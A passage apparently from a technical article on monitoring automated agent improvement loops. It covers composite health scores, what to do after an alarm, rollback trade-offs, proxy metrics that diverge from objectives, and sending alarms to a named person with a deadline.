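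GitHub notes that such a jump could mean either that the workflows had improved or that something holding the score down was now gone. It attributes most of the rise to one coding agent, whose share of merged changes rose by 6 percentage points to 67%. That doesn't explain how a 6-point rise in one component could produce most of a 20-point rise in the total. The same review found two workflows that had failed every day for at least five days, a permissions fault that blocked at least three groups of agents, and 87 workflows with no recent runs.

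The score could also have risen because failing workflows stopped running and dropped out of the calculation, as happened with patients who died in the lorcainide trial. GitHub doesn't explain how its health score treats the 87 inactive workflows, so it is unclear whether this contributed to the jump.

A monitor should therefore log each component, its weight and the number of items it covers. Li and Li's factory score, for instance, combines eight measures, giving 40% of the weight to production efficiency and 30% to the efficiency of the automated vehicles. A three-point rise in the score could come from a 7.5-point gain in production efficiency alone or a 10-point gain in vehicle efficiency alone. An owner who wants more finished products would value the production gain much more.

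### What to do after an alarm

The first response to an alarm should be to measure the current version and the reference again, since short windows often produce false alarms. If the alarm was correct, the best response depends on whether the objective has fallen or only stopped improving.

When the objective gets worse, the workflow can roll back to the reference. Arbor does this automatically when a change fails its benchmark or correctness checks. Rolling back is less useful when the objective is flat. At cycle 4 of the worked log, rolling back would restore a draft with 48 violations and the same makespan after repair as the current draft.

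The main drawback of automatic rollback is that it removes changes whose benefit would come later. In one Arbor session, three earlier changes altered how the system spent its time, and a fourth then raised throughput by 17.3%, the largest gain of the session. Prakriya and colleagues observe that such opportunities can be invisible early on. A change's effect can also depend on the state of the system. One memory optimisation improved performance in three sessions but reduced it by 3% in a fourth, where earlier changes had altered the memory layout it depended on.

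Organon shows that a strict rule for keeping programs can discard ones that lead to later gains. On a database task, the agent had long since removed a program with a mediocre overall score, but all the leading programs descended from the one new version built from it. On another task, every large gain from a redesign started from a short program, but the rule of keeping only the top scorers had been removing short programs. The agent changed the rule to protect the best short program.

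A workflow can reduce this drawback by saving rejected versions and letting the agent develop an idea on a separate copy for a fixed number of cycles. The reference stays in use during those cycles, so a bad idea wastes computing time but doesn't harm the live product. The copy replaces the reference only if the objective has improved by the end. This wouldn't help an idea that needs more cycles than the limit allows, and each extra copy uses up readings.

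If the proxy is still improving while the objective is flat, the owner should probably change the proxy. In the worked log, the agent could work directly on the makespan after repair. A new proxy needs testing on past changes. Its scores can't be compared with the old proxy's, so the monitor can calculate the new proxy for the saved versions. The A-Evolve system made this kind of change to its search rule after experiments showed which puzzles were raising only the development score.

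Stopping saves money but gives up any later breakthrough, such as the one that followed Organon's 41-attempt stall. If 40 more attempts would cost $200 and a success would be worth $1,000, continuing makes sense only if the chance of success is above one in five. The owner can estimate that chance from earlier stalls in similar workflows, though few owners will have many examples.

A person can investigate causes that the monitor doesn't measure, but people have limited time and may ignore frequent alarms. GitHub's analyzer automatically filed an issue for the two workflows that had failed for at least five days. Its review also listed a build fault that was causing 37% of runs to fail and had gone unresolved for more than 90 days. An alarm should therefore go to a named person with a deadline, and the monitor should pause the workflow if nobody responds by then.
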